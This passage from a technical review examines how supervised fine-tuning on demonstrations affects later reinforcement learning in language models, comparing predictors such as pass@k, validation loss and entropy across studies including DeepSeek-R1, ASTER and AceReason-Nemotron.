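| Llama3-8B-Instruct | mathematics solutions by QwQ-32B or DeepSeek-R1, from the Llama-Nemotron dataset | MATH |
| Mistral-NeMo-12B-Instruct | the SFT set released with AceReason-Nemotron 1.1 | DeepScaleR |
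| Qwen3-4B-Base | the same | DeepScaleR |

The researchers made two kinds of comparison. In the first, they took demonstrations from a single source and varied how many they used and how often they repeated them. In the second, they kept the training recipe fixed at one pass and varied whether they used the shortest solutions, the longest, a random sample or a mixture.

Each RL run made three passes over the problems, with 16 attempts at each, and took up to five days on eight A100 GPUs, or 960 GPU hours. The researchers did at least four runs for each SFT recipe. They tested several checkpoints from each run and kept the best result. The score was average accuracy on seven mathematics benchmarks, from GSM8K's grade-school problems to AIME 2025, with 64 attempts per problem. The whole study took more than a million GPU hours.

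### How repetition and short examples inflate the score

When Mistral was trained repeatedly on the same demonstrations, its accuracy after SFT kept improving for up to four passes, but its accuracy after RL stopped improving after two. In one set of Llama experiments, a model trained on varied, unrepeated data scored 5 points lower on MATH-500 after SFT than one trained on repeated data, but nearly 6 points higher after RL.

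Some repetition helps. With the same SFT computation, two passes over half the examples usually work better than one pass over all of them, both before and after RL. But the SFT score doesn't show when to stop adding passes.

Short solutions had a similar effect. Llama improved quickly when it trained on the shortest ones, but ended up well below models trained on random samples. Kang and colleagues point out that short solutions are closer to what the model already writes and so easier to learn. This fits the earlier evidence that training a model on solutions close to its own writing is not enough to prepare it for RL.

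The shortest solutions also belong to very easy problems. In one, an 18-metre train passes a pole in 9 seconds, and the task is to find how long it takes to pass a 36-metre bridge. The train moves at 2 metres per second and must cover 54 metres, so the answer is 27 seconds. In another, the probability of snow on 1 January is given as 1/20, and the task is to find the probability for the next 1 January. The solution contains about 750 tokens on whether this is a trick before the answer, 1/20. It repeats "wait" and "let me think again", although there is nothing to correct. Selecting by length therefore also selected by difficulty, and either length or difficulty could explain the smaller gain from RL.

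### What tracked the final result

The researchers compared three measurements of each starting checkpoint: ordinary accuracy, pass@64, and loss on held-out demonstrations. The table gives each measurement's rank correlation with accuracy after RL. A value of 1 means the measurement ranked the checkpoints in the same order as their accuracy after RL, and 0 means the two orders were unrelated.

| What varied | Model | Checkpoints | Accuracy after SFT | Validation loss | Pass@64 |
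|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amount of training | Llama3-8B | 16 | 0.75 | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| Amount of training | Mistral-12B | 10 | 0.78 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Choice of examples | Llama3-8B | 17 | 0.69 | – | 0.94 |
| Choice of examples | Mistral-12B | 12 | 0.70 | – | 0.98 |

Accuracy after SFT is useful for ruling out bad checkpoints, since a correlation of 0.7 would be enough to identify most of them. It is least reliable among the highest-scoring checkpoints, where the choice matters most, and the checkpoint with the best SFT score often did not produce the best final model.

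Kang and colleagues also tested whether the measurements could predict the final score itself. They fitted a straight line to a random half of the checkpoints, used it to predict the other half, and repeated this 100 times. The table gives the average $R^2$, the share of the variation in final scores that the predictions accounted for.

| What varied | Model | Accuracy after SFT | Validation loss | Pass@64 |
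|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amount of training | Llama3-8B | 0.57 | 0.88 | 0.87 |
| Amount of training | Mistral-12B | 0.29 | 0.79 | 0.57 |
| Choice of examples | Llama3-8B | 0.58 | – | 0.92 |
| Choice of examples | Mistral-12B | 0.73 | – | 0.98 |

Pass@64 did much worse in the second row, although it ranked the same checkpoints well. In the Llama experiments that varied the choice of examples, fitting the line to only three checkpoints still gave an $R^2$ of 0.89 for the other 14. A developer could therefore run RL from three checkpoints and forecast the results for the rest.

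Each of these correlations rests on only 10 to 17 checkpoints. With 16 checkpoints, a rank correlation of 0.75 is compatible with true values from roughly 0.4 to 0.9. The correlations for the choice of examples are averages over three groups with different SFT budgets, so each Mistral group had about four checkpoints. In a group of four, swapping two adjacent ranks lowers a perfect correlation to 0.8. The result is still convincing because pass@64 predicted the RL result better than accuracy did in every row of both tables. Keeping the best of several RL runs probably made the final scores more predictable, so the correlation is likely to be weaker for a developer who runs RL only once.

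Pass@64 probably predicts the result of reinforcement learning because GRPO can reinforce only the correct answers that the model samples. But it also counts lucky guesses, which are much more common when a problem has few possible answers than when the answer can be almost any number. A Knights and Knaves puzzle with seven characters has 128 possible answers, so a model that guesses at random would solve 0.8% of such puzzles on one attempt and 39% within 64 attempts. A model could therefore get a high pass@64 on these puzzles without reasoning.

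### Validation loss and overconfidence

Validation loss is the SFT loss on demonstrations the model did not train on. When Kang and colleagues trained a model repeatedly on the same examples, this loss eventually rose sharply, even while benchmark accuracy kept improving. The more the loss rose, the less the model gained from RL.

Loss and accuracy can change independently because accuracy depends heavily on the model's most likely token, while loss depends on all the probabilities. Suppose that at some point in a solution, 90% of demonstrations continue one way and 10% another. A model that gives these continuations probabilities of 90% and 10% has an average loss of 0.33. If further training changes the probabilities to 99.9% and 0.1%, the loss rises to 0.69. The most likely continuation is still the same, so accuracy may not fall, but the model is now 100 times less likely to produce the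 alternative. If a problem needs that alternative, RL will have far fewer successful attempts to reinforce.

Held-out loss is only useful for comparing checkpoints trained on the same kind of demonstration. Different datasets have different held-out examples, and some text, such as the routine arithmetic in DeepSeek-R1's solutions, is easier to predict however well the model reasons. Testing every model on one shared set is also unfair, because it favours models trained on text in that style.

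Validation loss would be very misleading for a student trained on rule-based traces. A program that uses a few stock sentences produces text that is extremely easy to predict, so the student could have a very low validation loss and still be a poor starting point for RL. Validation loss could still help to decide how long to train on a single set of such traces.

### The model that did not fit

Qwen3-4B-Base behaved differently from the other two models. As the researchers added demonstrations, its accuracy after SFT rose substantially, but its accuracy after RL stayed the same. They concluded that Qwen3 did not appear to benefit from these datasets and left it out when they tested the predictors.

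Qwen3's final accuracy was "the same" only across the runs that varied the number of examples. Repeating the same examples made it worse. Training on the longest solutions, or on 10,000 of the longest mixed with 10,000 of the shortest, made it visibly better, while the other selections by length made it significantly worse. It would be useful to know whether pass@64 predicted these differences. Qwen3 is the newest of the three models and probably saw the most reasoning text in pretraining, so it is the closest to the models that developers train now.

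### Why other studies found weaker correlations

*Good SFT Optimizes for SFT, Better SFT Prepares for Reinforcement Learning*, which introduced PEAR, reports weaker evidence for pass@k. When Zhang and colleagues varied the SFT loss, neither accuracy nor pass@128 before RL reliably predicted how the checkpoints ranked after RL. Their published scores give the following rank correlations with accuracy after RL.

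| Measurement before RL | 1.7B student | 4B student |
|---|---|---|
| Pass@1 | 0.40 (12 checkpoints) | 0.49 (8 checkpoints) |
| Pass@8 | −0.14 (12 checkpoints) | 0.13 (8 checkpoints) |
| Pass@128 | −0.47 (9 checkpoints) | – |

Across the nine checkpoints, higher pass@128 went with worse results after reinforcement learning, but this correlation is unreliable. Two of the pass@128 values are the suspect ones that fall below pass@8, and without them the correlation is 0.06. With only nine checkpoints, any correlation between about −0.7 and 0.7 could easily arise by chance. These scores therefore don't support using pass@k to choose a loss, but they are too noisy to be strong evidence against it.

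Pass@k can fail to predict the result of RL. The loss that skips unlikely tokens gave the 1.7B student a pass@128 of 56%, one of the highest in the comparison, yet RL made that checkpoint worse. The checkpoint could evidently reach correct answers, so something else went wrong during RL. Pass@k does not measure whether an update on one problem helps with others, which the influence formula of Cen and colleagues suggests is important.

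#### When every run ends in the same place

The correlations in *Reinforcement Learning Restores Reasoning after Corrupted SFT* range from −0.06 for pass@1 to 0.00 for pass@32. Misra and colleagues conclude that strong reasoning after SFT is not necessary for successful RL, but their final scores may have varied too little for any measurement to predict them.

After RL, even the worst run from damaged solutions scored only 1.83 points below the undamaged baseline. If the final scores of the 361 runs roughly follow a bell curve around that baseline, this gap implies a standard deviation of about 0.6 points. Random variation between RL runs could easily produce that much spread.

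Suppose that the true differences between starting checkpoints have a standard deviation of $s$ and that chance adds variation with a standard deviation of $e$. Even a perfect predictor then has an expected correlation of only about

$$r_{\max} = \frac{s}{\sqrt{s^2 + e^2}}$$

With $e = 0.6$, the limit is about 0.3 when the true differences are 0.2 points and 0.99 when they are 5 points. The damaged demonstrations are therefore a poor test of any predictor. Running RL several times from one checkpoint would show how much of the 0.6 points is due to chance.

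Still, the result is more than a statistical artefact, because the SFT scores suggested a gap of over 40 points and the actual gap was under 2. A developer who discarded the damaged checkpoints for their low scores would have lost good starting points. The three-line examples in the same paper would make a better test, because some of them raised the final score by 9 points.

*PRIOR* (2026), a study of reasoning before tool calls, reports a smaller example of runs that converge. Three checkpoints scored 59.3%, 47.4% and 43.5% with tools before RL, and 67.7%, 67.7% and 66.2% after it. Without tools, the same starting checkpoints ranked in the opposite order, scoring 59.7%, 62.1% and 63.5%. A single SFT score can therefore depend as much on the test conditions as on the checkpoint.

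The three larger studies also differed in what they changed. Kang and colleagues changed the amount and selection of data, and their models' final scores differed enough to predict. Zhang and colleagues changed the loss, which can alter how a model responds to RL without changing what it can solve. Misra and colleagues changed the correctness of the solutions, and RL almost completely repaired the effect of the incorrect ones. A measurement that works for choosing the number of passes may therefore not work for choosing a loss.

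### Choosing when to stop SFT

Several studies started RL from different checkpoints of the same SFT run, keeping the data and loss fixed. Either too little or too much SFT can hurt the result. In *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (2025), RL generalised worse from the checkpoint at 1,000 SFT steps than from later ones because the model had not yet learned the necessary reasoning patterns.

#### Finding security flaws

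In *From SFT to RL*, Li, Yu and Wang (2026) trained Qwen3-4B to find security flaws in C and C++ code. Each test problem paired flawed code with its repaired version, and the model had to find the flaw in the first and recognise that the second no longer had it. DeepSeek-R1 generated the demonstrations, and another language model set the RL reward by checking whether Qwen3-4B's explanation identified the true cause of the flaw.

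Accuracy after SFT rose with each checkpoint tested, up to five passes. But after GRPO, the model that started from five passes was 9.1% less accurate than the one that started from three, a difference of about 2 points on scores of around 20%. Its pass@8 also fell sharply, which suggests that its attempts had become too alike. GRPO without any SFT was much worse than either.

In one test case, the code called a function that reserves memory and used the result without checking whether the call had failed. The model that began RL after three passes of SFT considered that the call might fail, while the model that began after five passes missed it. This single case is weak evidence, but it illustrates the kind of possibility that a model can stop considering after too much SFT.

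The same checkpoints ranked differently when the next stage was DPO (direct preference optimization), which trains on fixed pairs of better and worse responses. Starting DPO after five passes of SFT gave 34.9% higher accuracy than starting after one. In DPO, the model does not have to find new correct answers during training, so a loss of variety should matter less. If that is the reason, the best checkpoint depends on which training method comes next.

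#### Reasoning with a Python tool

Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report a more severe failure in *Teaching Thinking Models to Reason with Tools*. They used demonstrations from GPT-OSS-120B to teach Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking to run Python code while solving mathematics problems. They started separate RL runs after 1, 8 and 16 passes of SFT. The runs started after 1 and 16 passes collapsed, even though the model's pass@1 was higher after 16 passes than after 8.

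After one pass, the model called the tool often but not usefully. It repeated checks, got stuck in loops and ran out of space, and RL amplified these behaviors. By eight passes, its tool calls contributed to the solutions, and pass@1 and pass@8 had improved.

The collapse after 16 passes seems to have had a different cause. RL systems usually generate attempts with one program and compute updates with another, and the two give slightly different probabilities for the same token. This discrepancy was about five times as large after 16 passes as after eight. Cheng and colleagues suggest that the model had begun to overfit the teacher and was producing extremely improbable tokens, which make the updates unreliable. Accuracy and pass@k do not measure the discrepancy, but comparing the two programs' probabilities on a batch of attempts does, and takes very little computation.

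One paper recommends choosing a checkpoint by its pass@k and the length of its attempts. Its experiment compared only three checkpoints, so it is better evidence for choosing a middle checkpoint than for relying on these two measurements. The RL software may also have caused part of the problem. In later runs, making the generation and training programs use the same parts of the network for each token kept the discrepancy between them under control. This might have kept the run that started after 16 passes over the demonstrations from failing.

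#### Does entropy give an earlier warning?

In *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR*, Aphale and Liu (2026) trained two code-writing models on 5,000 programming problems for different lengths of time. They then ran 400 steps of GRPO with groups of eight attempts, and repeated everything with three random seeds. The table gives results for the smaller model, Qwen2.5-Coder-3B. The last column is the highest pass@10 it reached during RL.

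| Passes of SFT | Entropy before RL | Pass@1 before RL | Best pass@10 during RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.227 | 15.1% | 80.6% |
| 1.9 | 0.163 | 16.3% | 75.0% |
| 2.9 | 0.156 | 15.9% | 67.1% |
| 3.8 | 0.171 | 17.3% | 60.8% |
| 5.8 | 0.120 | 18.7% | 48.1% |

Accuracy before reinforcement learning ranked the checkpoints in almost the reverse order of their final results, with a rank correlation of −0.75. Entropy had a correlation of +0.69. Pass@64 was between 90% and 93% for every checkpoint, a range too narrow to be of much use in distinguishing them. A smaller $k$ or harder problems might have worked better. The share of partly solved problems would probably have been misleading too. If every problem had the average success rate, the share of groups with both correct and incorrect answers would rise from about 73% after one pass to 81% after 5.8 passes.

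The size of the reversal depends on how one measures it. The peak scores of the first and last checkpoints in the table differ by 32 points. In a fuller evaluation after RL, with 128 attempts per problem, they scored 59.7% and 55.3% on pass@10, a gap of about 4 points. All five models also scored lower on pass@10 after RL than before it, so the comparison partly reflects how much RL lowered each model's score.

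Entropy did not predict the RL result for the larger model, DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B. Its entropy fell from 0.399 to 0.185 over the same range of SFT, but its pass@10 after RL stayed between 84% and 88%, and the checkpoint with the highest entropy scored lowest. This model solved at least 35% of the problems on a single attempt, so its groups nearly always contained a success. Low entropy may be a problem mainly for models that start with low accuracy.

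Aphale and Liu measured entropy only at the point where the response begins. This takes almost no compute, but a model's uncertainty about its first token is weak evidence of how many ways it can solve a problem. In the earlier comparison of entropy-preserving losses, the loss with the highest entropy ranked third after RL, so higher entropy does not always predict a better result.

### What each measurement costs

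A predictor is worth using only if it takes much less compute than RL. Sampling 64 attempts at 500 problems takes 32,000 responses, while three passes of RL over the 7,500 training problems in MATH, with 16 attempts each, take 360,000 responses plus the compute for model updates. Li, Yu and Wang used about 384 GPU hours for GRPO and 16 for all their SFT and preference training. But Misra and colleagues needed less than 3 GPU hours for one RL run with a 1-billion-parameter model. When RL runs are that short, it makes more sense to run RL from every checkpoint than to use a predictor.

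Kang and colleagues suggest that, among checkpoints trained on the same data, a developer first drop any that has both lower accuracy and higher validation loss than another, then rank the rest by pass@k. This seems sensible for choosing how much data to use or which examples to include, if $k$ is small enough for the checkpoints' scores to differ. For rule-based traces, sampling 64 attempts per problem from Yao and colleagues' checkpoints would be a test that needs little compute, and it would work best on iGSM, where guessing rarely succeeds.

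The share of partly solved problems has the most direct link to GRPO, but the evidence that it predicts the result of RL is weak. When Li, Yu and Wang removed every pair that the model got right in all or none of eight attempts, accuracy after RL fell from 18.8% to 16.0%. Cen and colleagues also had no success with similar filtering. A problem that the model never solves at the start may become solvable later in the run, so a count made before RL can leave out problems that the model could learn from.

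| Measurement | Evidence for it | Evidence against it | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy after SFT | Correlations of 0.69 to 0.78 in Kang and colleagues | Near zero in Misra and colleagues; −0.75 for one model in Aphale and Liu; wrong choice in Cheng and colleagues and Li, Yu and Wang | A few attempts per problem |
| Pass@k with a large k | Correlations of 0.92 to 0.98 in Kang and colleagues | No clear relation across losses in Zhang and colleagues; almost flat in Aphale and Liu; inflated by guessing when few answers are possible | At least k attempts per problem |
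| Validation loss | Correlations of 0.90 and 0.94 in Kang and colleagues | Cannot compare different datasets; favours predictable text | One pass over held-out demonstrations, with no sampling |
| Entropy | Correlation of 0.69 for one model in Aphale and Liu | Wrong order for their other model; the highest-entropy loss came third in Wang, Gu and colleagues | Almost nothing at a single position; a batch of responses for a full average |
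| Share of partly solved problems | Highest for the BRIDGE checkpoints of Cen and colleagues, which gained most from RL | Training only on such problems did not help Cen and colleagues and hurt in Li, Yu and Wang | About eight attempts per RL problem |

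## Reports from larger models and tool-using agents

Nearly all the RL runs described so far used models with 12 billion parameters or fewer, and many used puzzles that a program can generate. Developers of larger models have also described the demonstrations they chose for mathematics, programming and tool use. Most of these reports cover one recipe that worked, so they provide less evidence about cause and effect than the puzzle experiments do.

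### DeepSeek-R1 with and without initial demonstrations

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes two models trained from the same 671-billion-parameter base, DeepSeek-V3-Base. R1-Zero began with GRPO, without SFT, and received rewards for correct answers and for putting its reasoning between the right tags. Its accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. R1 began with SFT on a few thousand demonstrations.

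The developers added the demonstrations mainly for users. R1-Zero's output mixed English with Chinese and was hard to read, and the developers wanted reasoning in a conversational first-person style. They sampled solutions from R1-Zero, kept readable ones with correct answers, and had DeepSeek-V3 rewrite them. The demonstrations therefore came from a model that had already been through RL, as did the re-distilled solutions of Chen, Gao and Wu.

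The table gives scores in per cent. The final model went through a second round of SFT and RL on broader data.

| Benchmark | RL alone (R1-Zero) | After initial demonstrations | After RL from that checkpoint | Final R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 77.9 | 59.0 | 74.0 | 79.8 |
| CNMO 2024 (mathematics) | 88.1 | 58.0 | 73.9 | 78.8 |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 75.8 | 66.1 | 70.7 | 71.5 |
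| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 50.0 | 57.5 | 63.5 | 65.9 |
| IF-Eval (following instructions) | 46.6 | 71.7 | 72.0 | 83.3 |

After the first round of RL, the model that had started from demonstrations was worse than R1-Zero at mathematics and science but better at programming and following instructions. The demonstrations may not be the cause of these differences, because the two RL runs also differed. Late in training, the developers raised R1-Zero's limit to 65,536 tokens per attempt, and its performance jumped. The other run limited each attempt to 32,768 tokens. It also rewarded the model for keeping to one language, which the developers found slightly lowers performance.

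The developers argue that SFT on human solutions can hold back RL because such solutions often leave out reflection and verification. The same argument would apply to many rule-based traces. But this comparison doesn't test the argument, because the developers chose initial demonstrations that included reflection and verification. R1-Zero had probably seen plenty of worked reasoning too. Its pretraining data included web pages with many answers written by OpenAI's models, and the developers credit pretraining with enabling the base model to produce plausible solutions for RL to reinforce.

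### The case for a stronger SFT checkpoint

Liu and colleagues make the strongest case that developers should aim for the best model they can get from SFT. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on solutions by DeepSeek-R1, and accuracy rose with each of their seven datasets. The first four added new problems with one solution each, and the later ones also added more solutions per problem. A regression suggested that new problems helped more than extra solutions, though it fitted three parameters to seven data points.

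They then ran the mathematics stages of RL from three checkpoints. Two were models trained on their own fifth and seventh datasets, and the third was DeepSeek's published 7-billion-parameter model distilled from R1. On AIME 2024, the model trained on the seventh dataset led the one trained on the fifth by 6.6 points before these stages and by 1.6 points after them. DeepSeek's model started level with the model trained on the fifth dataset and finished at a similar level.

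A final gap of 1.6 points is barely distinguishable from noise. Liu and colleagues estimate that an AIME 2024 score has a standard deviation of 0.7 points with 64 attempts per problem, so the difference between two models' scores has a standard deviation of about 1 point. That estimate includes only the variation from sampling answers, and a second RL run from the same checkpoint could differ by more.

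Their finished model gives better support because it can be compared with the team's previous model, AceReason-Nemotron 1.0, which started RL from DeepSeek's student. The last two columns show the newer model's lead.

| Benchmark | Version 1.0, before and after RL | Version 1.1, before and after RL | Lead before RL | Lead after RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 55.5 → 69.0 | 62.0 → 72.6 | 6.5 | 3.6 |
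| AIME 2025 | 39.0 → 53.6 | 48.4 → 64.8 | 9.4 | 11.2 |
| HMMT 2025 | 26.3 → 33.9 | 31.1 → 42.9 | 4.8 | 9.0 |
| LiveCodeBench v5 | 37.6 → 51.8 | 48.8 → 57.2 | 11.2 | 5.4 |
| LiveCodeBench v6 | 34.1 → 44.1 | 43.8 → 52.1 | 9.7 | 8.0 |

The lead grew during RL on the two 2025 mathematics competitions. Liu and colleagues say they used the same RL recipe and data for both models, although version 1.1 finished with an additional round of mathematics RL that version 1.0 may not have had. Even so, the better SFT checkpoint led to the better final model on every benchmark in the table.

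RL settings also affected the result. From one checkpoint, a single stage of RL reached 64.6% on AIME 2024 with a sampling temperature of 0.6, 67.6% with 0.85 and 65.3% with 1.0. These differences are larger than the final gap between the fifth and seventh datasets, so a poorly chosen temperature could make a good checkpoint look bad.

Software errors during SFT can also leave a model poorly prepared for RL. *SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning* (2026) examined claims that combining demonstrations and RL in a single stage beats running them in sequence. It found two bugs in the SFT software used for a baseline. Fixing both raised average accuracy after SFT from 48.3% to 53.8%, with nearly all of the improvement coming from the fix to the optimiser. RL from a correctly trained checkpoint started with a higher reward and ended with a higher score. It reached 57.0%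 on mathematics, compared with 53.2% for the best single-stage method.

These results are good evidence for training properly on plenty of varied demonstrations. They don't show that researchers can use the SFT score to choose between different kinds of demonstration, because Liu and colleagues used long solutions by DeepSeek-R1 throughout. Liu and colleagues also found that accuracy after SFT kept rising until about the fifth pass over the data, but they did not test how the number of SFT passes affected accuracy after RL. Kang and colleagues did, and found that the extra accuracy from repetition could disappear after RL.

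### Changing the demonstrations on realistic problems

Outside puzzles, the closest thing to a controlled swap is *Selecting Diverse SFT Traces Improves Post-RL Generalization* (2026). One model, Qwen3-4B-Thinking-2507, wrote all the candidate solutions. At each of three SFT budgets, the researchers selected one set of solutions that took different routes and another that took similar routes. After identical GRPO, models trained on the diverse sets scored 3.4 to 6.2 points higher, averaged over ten competition mathematics benchmarks.

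Unlike the comparison between program-written and teacher-written traces, this one rules out the teacher's style and the amount of data as explanations. However, the score was pass@8, which favours a model whose attempts vary, so the advantage in ordinary accuracy could be smaller.

To look for a cause, the same researchers sampled eight attempts at each of 64 problems from a related pair of OLMo3-7B checkpoints before RL. The checkpoint trained on diverse routes had slightly lower average accuracy, but it had both right and wrong attempts on 54.7% of the problems, compared with 46.9% for the other checkpoint. The direction of this difference fits the theory of GRPO, but the gap is only five problems.

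*TailSFT* also tested OLMo-3 7B, using a method that skips demonstrations the model already fits well during SFT and concentrates training on the rest. This raised pass@16 by up to 17 points and accuracy after GRPO by up to 4 points. Both figures are maximums, so they don't indicate the gains a developer should expect.

Choosing the highest-scoring demonstrations seems to matter less. In *OPD Before RL*, Wang and colleagues had a 32-billion-parameter teacher write eight answers to each of 4,500 medical questions and scored them against a list of criteria. They trained students on the best four, the worst four or a random four, using three random seeds. Students trained on the best answers started RL slightly ahead, but after 300 steps their average score was similar to that of students trained on the worst. The teacher was capable and could see the criteria, so even its worst answers may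 have been fairly good.

### Sparse and dense use of tools

The clearest large effect of demonstrations outside puzzles is in tool use. A model with access to Python can either reason in text and run one program at the end, or run many small programs and use each result to decide what to do next.

Cheng and colleagues give an example of the first habit. Before they trained it, Qwen3-30B-Thinking worked through a counting problem in text and got 75.625, which cannot be a count. It then called Python once to check, but the program used the same faulty assumptions, so it could not catch the error. The program rounded the result down, and the model answered 75. After training, the model ran code throughout the derivation and found the correct answer, 88.

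In *ASTER*, Zhang, He and colleagues (2026) studied how demonstrations encourage one habit or the other. They first compared five ways to start RL with Qwen3-4B-Thinking-2507.

- Two runs used no demonstrations. One rewarded only correct answers, and the other also required the model to use the tool.
- **ReTool** demonstrations took existing text solutions and replaced the calculations with code.
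- **DemyAgent** demonstrations came from a model specialised in programming.
- **ASTER** demonstrations were 45,000 solutions by GPT-OSS-20B, all with correct answers and code that ran without errors.

Most ReTool and DemyAgent demonstrations called the tool only once or twice, and models trained on them did no better after RL than the model that started RL without demonstrations. The model trained on ASTER demonstrations did best and kept using the tool heavily throughout RL. The ReTool and ASTER sets had problems of similar difficulty, but they also differed in teacher and size.

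The second experiment kept the teacher the same and grouped the 45,000 ASTER demonstrations by how many tool calls each contained. The table lists the starting points in order of AIME 2025 accuracy after the same RL. The number of SFT updates is an estimate from the batch size and the six passes over each set.

| Tool calls per demonstration | Demonstrations | Approximate SFT updates | Place after RL |
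|---|---|---|---|
| At least 9 | 4,000 | 190 | 1st |
| Any number | 45,000 | 2,100 | 2nd |
| At most 5 | 37,000 | 1,730 | 3rd |
| At most 1 | 22,000 | 1,030 | 4th |

The smallest set gave the best result, so more data cannot explain its advantage. Less SFT could explain part of it, but not the whole ranking, since the full set had the most updates and still came second. The dense demonstrations may also have covered harder problems, because a teacher is likely to call the tool more often when a problem is difficult. Training on a random selection of 4,000 demonstrations would show how much the smaller number mattered, and comparing demonstrations of the same problems would separate the effect of difficulty from that of tool use.

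Policy entropy stayed higher throughout RL after training on the dense set. In the first experiment, the ASTER model also had the highest entropy, and entropy fell faster in the ReTool run and the run that rewarded only correct answers. Zhang, He and colleagues take this as a sign of broader exploration. That is reasonable, but the dense demonstrations also changed the number of tool calls, and that change may explain the improved accuracy.

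The 4,000 dense demonstrations became the basis of the final recipe. The table gives accuracy on AIME 2025.

| Student | Original model, text only | After SFT, with tools | After RL, with tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 38.3% | 19.0% | 59.6% |
| Qwen3-4B | 72.7% | 54.6% | 85.0% |

SFT lowered the larger student's accuracy by 18 points, but RL then raised it to 12 points above the original model's. After RL, the student reached 90.0% accuracy when allowed to write up to about 90,000 tokens. A developer who judged the demonstrations by accuracy right after SFT would have rejected them. The comparison with the original model is not entirely fair, because that model worked without tools.

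The best starting point for one use may also be unsuitable for another. In a further test, Zhang, He and colleagues trained two models from the same demonstrations, allowing one 10 tool calls per attempt during RL and the other 50. With up to 256 calls at test time, the 50-call model scored 83.0% and the 10-call model 77.7%. With only two calls, the 50-call model scored 32.3% and the 10-call model 51.5%.

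#### Choosing a teacher the student can follow

Cheng and colleagues found a similar pattern when they compared two teachers that both scored 99.2% on AIME 2025. GPT-OSS-120B wrote short pieces of code, averaging 137 tokens, and reused earlier results. MiniMax-M2.7 wrote longer, self-contained programs and used the tool on only two-thirds of problems.

Each teacher supplied 16,000 demonstrations for Qwen3-4B-Thinking-2507. The student trained on GPT-OSS-120B's demonstrations was more accurate. It made about 29 tool calls and wrote 37,200 tokens per problem, while the other student made about one call and wrote 68,300 tokens. Cheng and colleagues suggest that a small model can write short programs more reliably. This comparison covered only SFT, but they built their RL recipe on the GPT-OSS-120B demonstrations and reached 96.7% on AIME 2025 with the 4-billion-parameter model.

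After SFT on tool-using demonstrations alone, the student's accuracy without tools on BeyondAIME, another mathematics test, fell from 54.3% to 34.1%. It wrote imaginary programs, made up their output and often ran out of space. Adding text-only solutions to the training data raised accuracy to 49.0%. Demonstrations that teach a new skill can therefore damage an ability that a benchmark for that skill doesn't measure.

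### What developers of large models filter out

*GLM-4.5V and GLM-4.1V-Thinking* (2025) describes models with 106 billion and 9 billion parameters that reason about images and text. The developers removed demonstrations with broken formatting, mixed languages, inconsistent styles or repetitive reasoning, because they had seen badly made data cause RL to become unstable or collapse. They also added good solutions sampled during RL to the SFT data and trained again.

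The developers found that RL still worked after SFT on noisy demonstrations, but clean, consistent ones gave more stable training and better final results. They give no figures for this comparison. The finding fits both the recovery from damaged GSM8K solutions and the harm done by more serious defects. It also shows that consistency has a practical benefit, since a fixed format makes answers easy to grade even when solutions follow different lines of reasoning.

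*The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026) describes a 230-billion-parameter model trained on demonstrations that were strictly checked and deliberately varied. The developers sampled many solutions, kept those that passed task-specific checks, and cleaned them in several stages. For office tasks, they rotated between strong teacher models and varied the software around them. They also collected several correct solutions to each reasoning problem, and report that this mainly improved performance on unfamiliar kinds of problem. *ZGCM-1* (2026) describes a more recent model for mathematics and search, whose developers filtered its demonstrations for correct answers and for consistency between tool calls and results.

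Filtering for correctness is thus standard practice, even though training on wrong answers worked just as well in some experiments. When a teacher can supply more correct solutions than a developer needs, the developer loses little by discarding the wrong ones and avoids the cases in which errors do harm.

#### Four thousand demonstrations or nine million

Developers disagree more about how much SFT should accomplish. The GLM developers see its role as teaching a style of thinking and do not expect it to add knowledge. *Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) instead describes SFT as a stage for building ability and "not a warm-up". The team, at Amazon, trained GLM-4.5-Air-Base, a 106-billion-parameter model, on 9 million demonstrations from public datasets.

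After SFT, the model scored 90.8% on AIME 2025. RL on reasoning problems then lowered that score to 88.0% but raised accuracy on the science test GPQA from 68.2% to 73.5%. Later stages of RL brought larger gains elsewhere, including 14 points on a test of following precise instructions. SFT seems to have left little room for RL to improve the model's competition mathematics. When a model is already this accurate, a small gain from RL doesn't indicate a bad starting checkpoint.

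The amounts of data are hard to compare because the starting models were so different. ASTER's 4,000 demonstrations taught tool use to a model that could already reason at length, while Rufus-Air's 9 million had to prepare a base model for conversation, mathematics, programming and tool use. Chang and colleagues acknowledge that some of their conclusions come from experience rather than full ablations. They trained on one large mixture, so it is impossible to tell from the final scores which parts prepared the model for RL.

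Newer work still runs SFT before RL, but where the two stages fit in the whole training process is changing. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) trains separate specialists with SFT followed by GRPO, so each specialist's RL still starts from demonstrations. It then uses on-policy distillation in place of the later RL stage, which had mixed different kinds of task.

### What large-scale reports can establish

These reports show that training recipes can work on difficult, realistic tasks, which puzzle experiments cannot show. They also rule out some general claims. R1-Zero shows that a sufficiently capable base model can improve greatly without a separate SFT stage, and ASTER shows that a large gain from RL can follow a large fall in accuracy after SFT.

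These reports are much less useful for explaining why a recipe worked. A developer who changes the teacher, the filters, the reward and the length limit between two models cannot attribute the improvement to any one of them. Large RL runs are also too expensive to repeat often, so a lucky run is hard to recognise. Developers publish the recipes behind their successful models, so they describe failed starting points briefly, if at all. For example, the GLM developers mention collapses caused by poor data, but not how many runs collapsed or which defects were responsible.

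Many of these reports depend on the same few teacher models, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. Liu and colleagues used solutions by DeepSeek-R1, and Rufus-Air's public datasets include solutions by DeepSeek-R1, QwQ-32B and GPT-OSS-120B. If long solutions by these models prepare a model well for RL for some reason other than their reflection or variety, all these recipes would benefit from it.

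None of these reports tests purely rule-based traces at scale. ReTool comes closest because its demonstrations insert code into existing solutions and keep most of their structure, but the underlying reasoning is still ordinary text. In the other reports, programs create problems and check answers while models write the reasoning. For example, DeepSeek-R1's RL data included generated logic and arithmetic puzzles. MiniMax's developers built spreadsheet tasks by working backwards from recorded operations, then had teacher models write the demonstrations.

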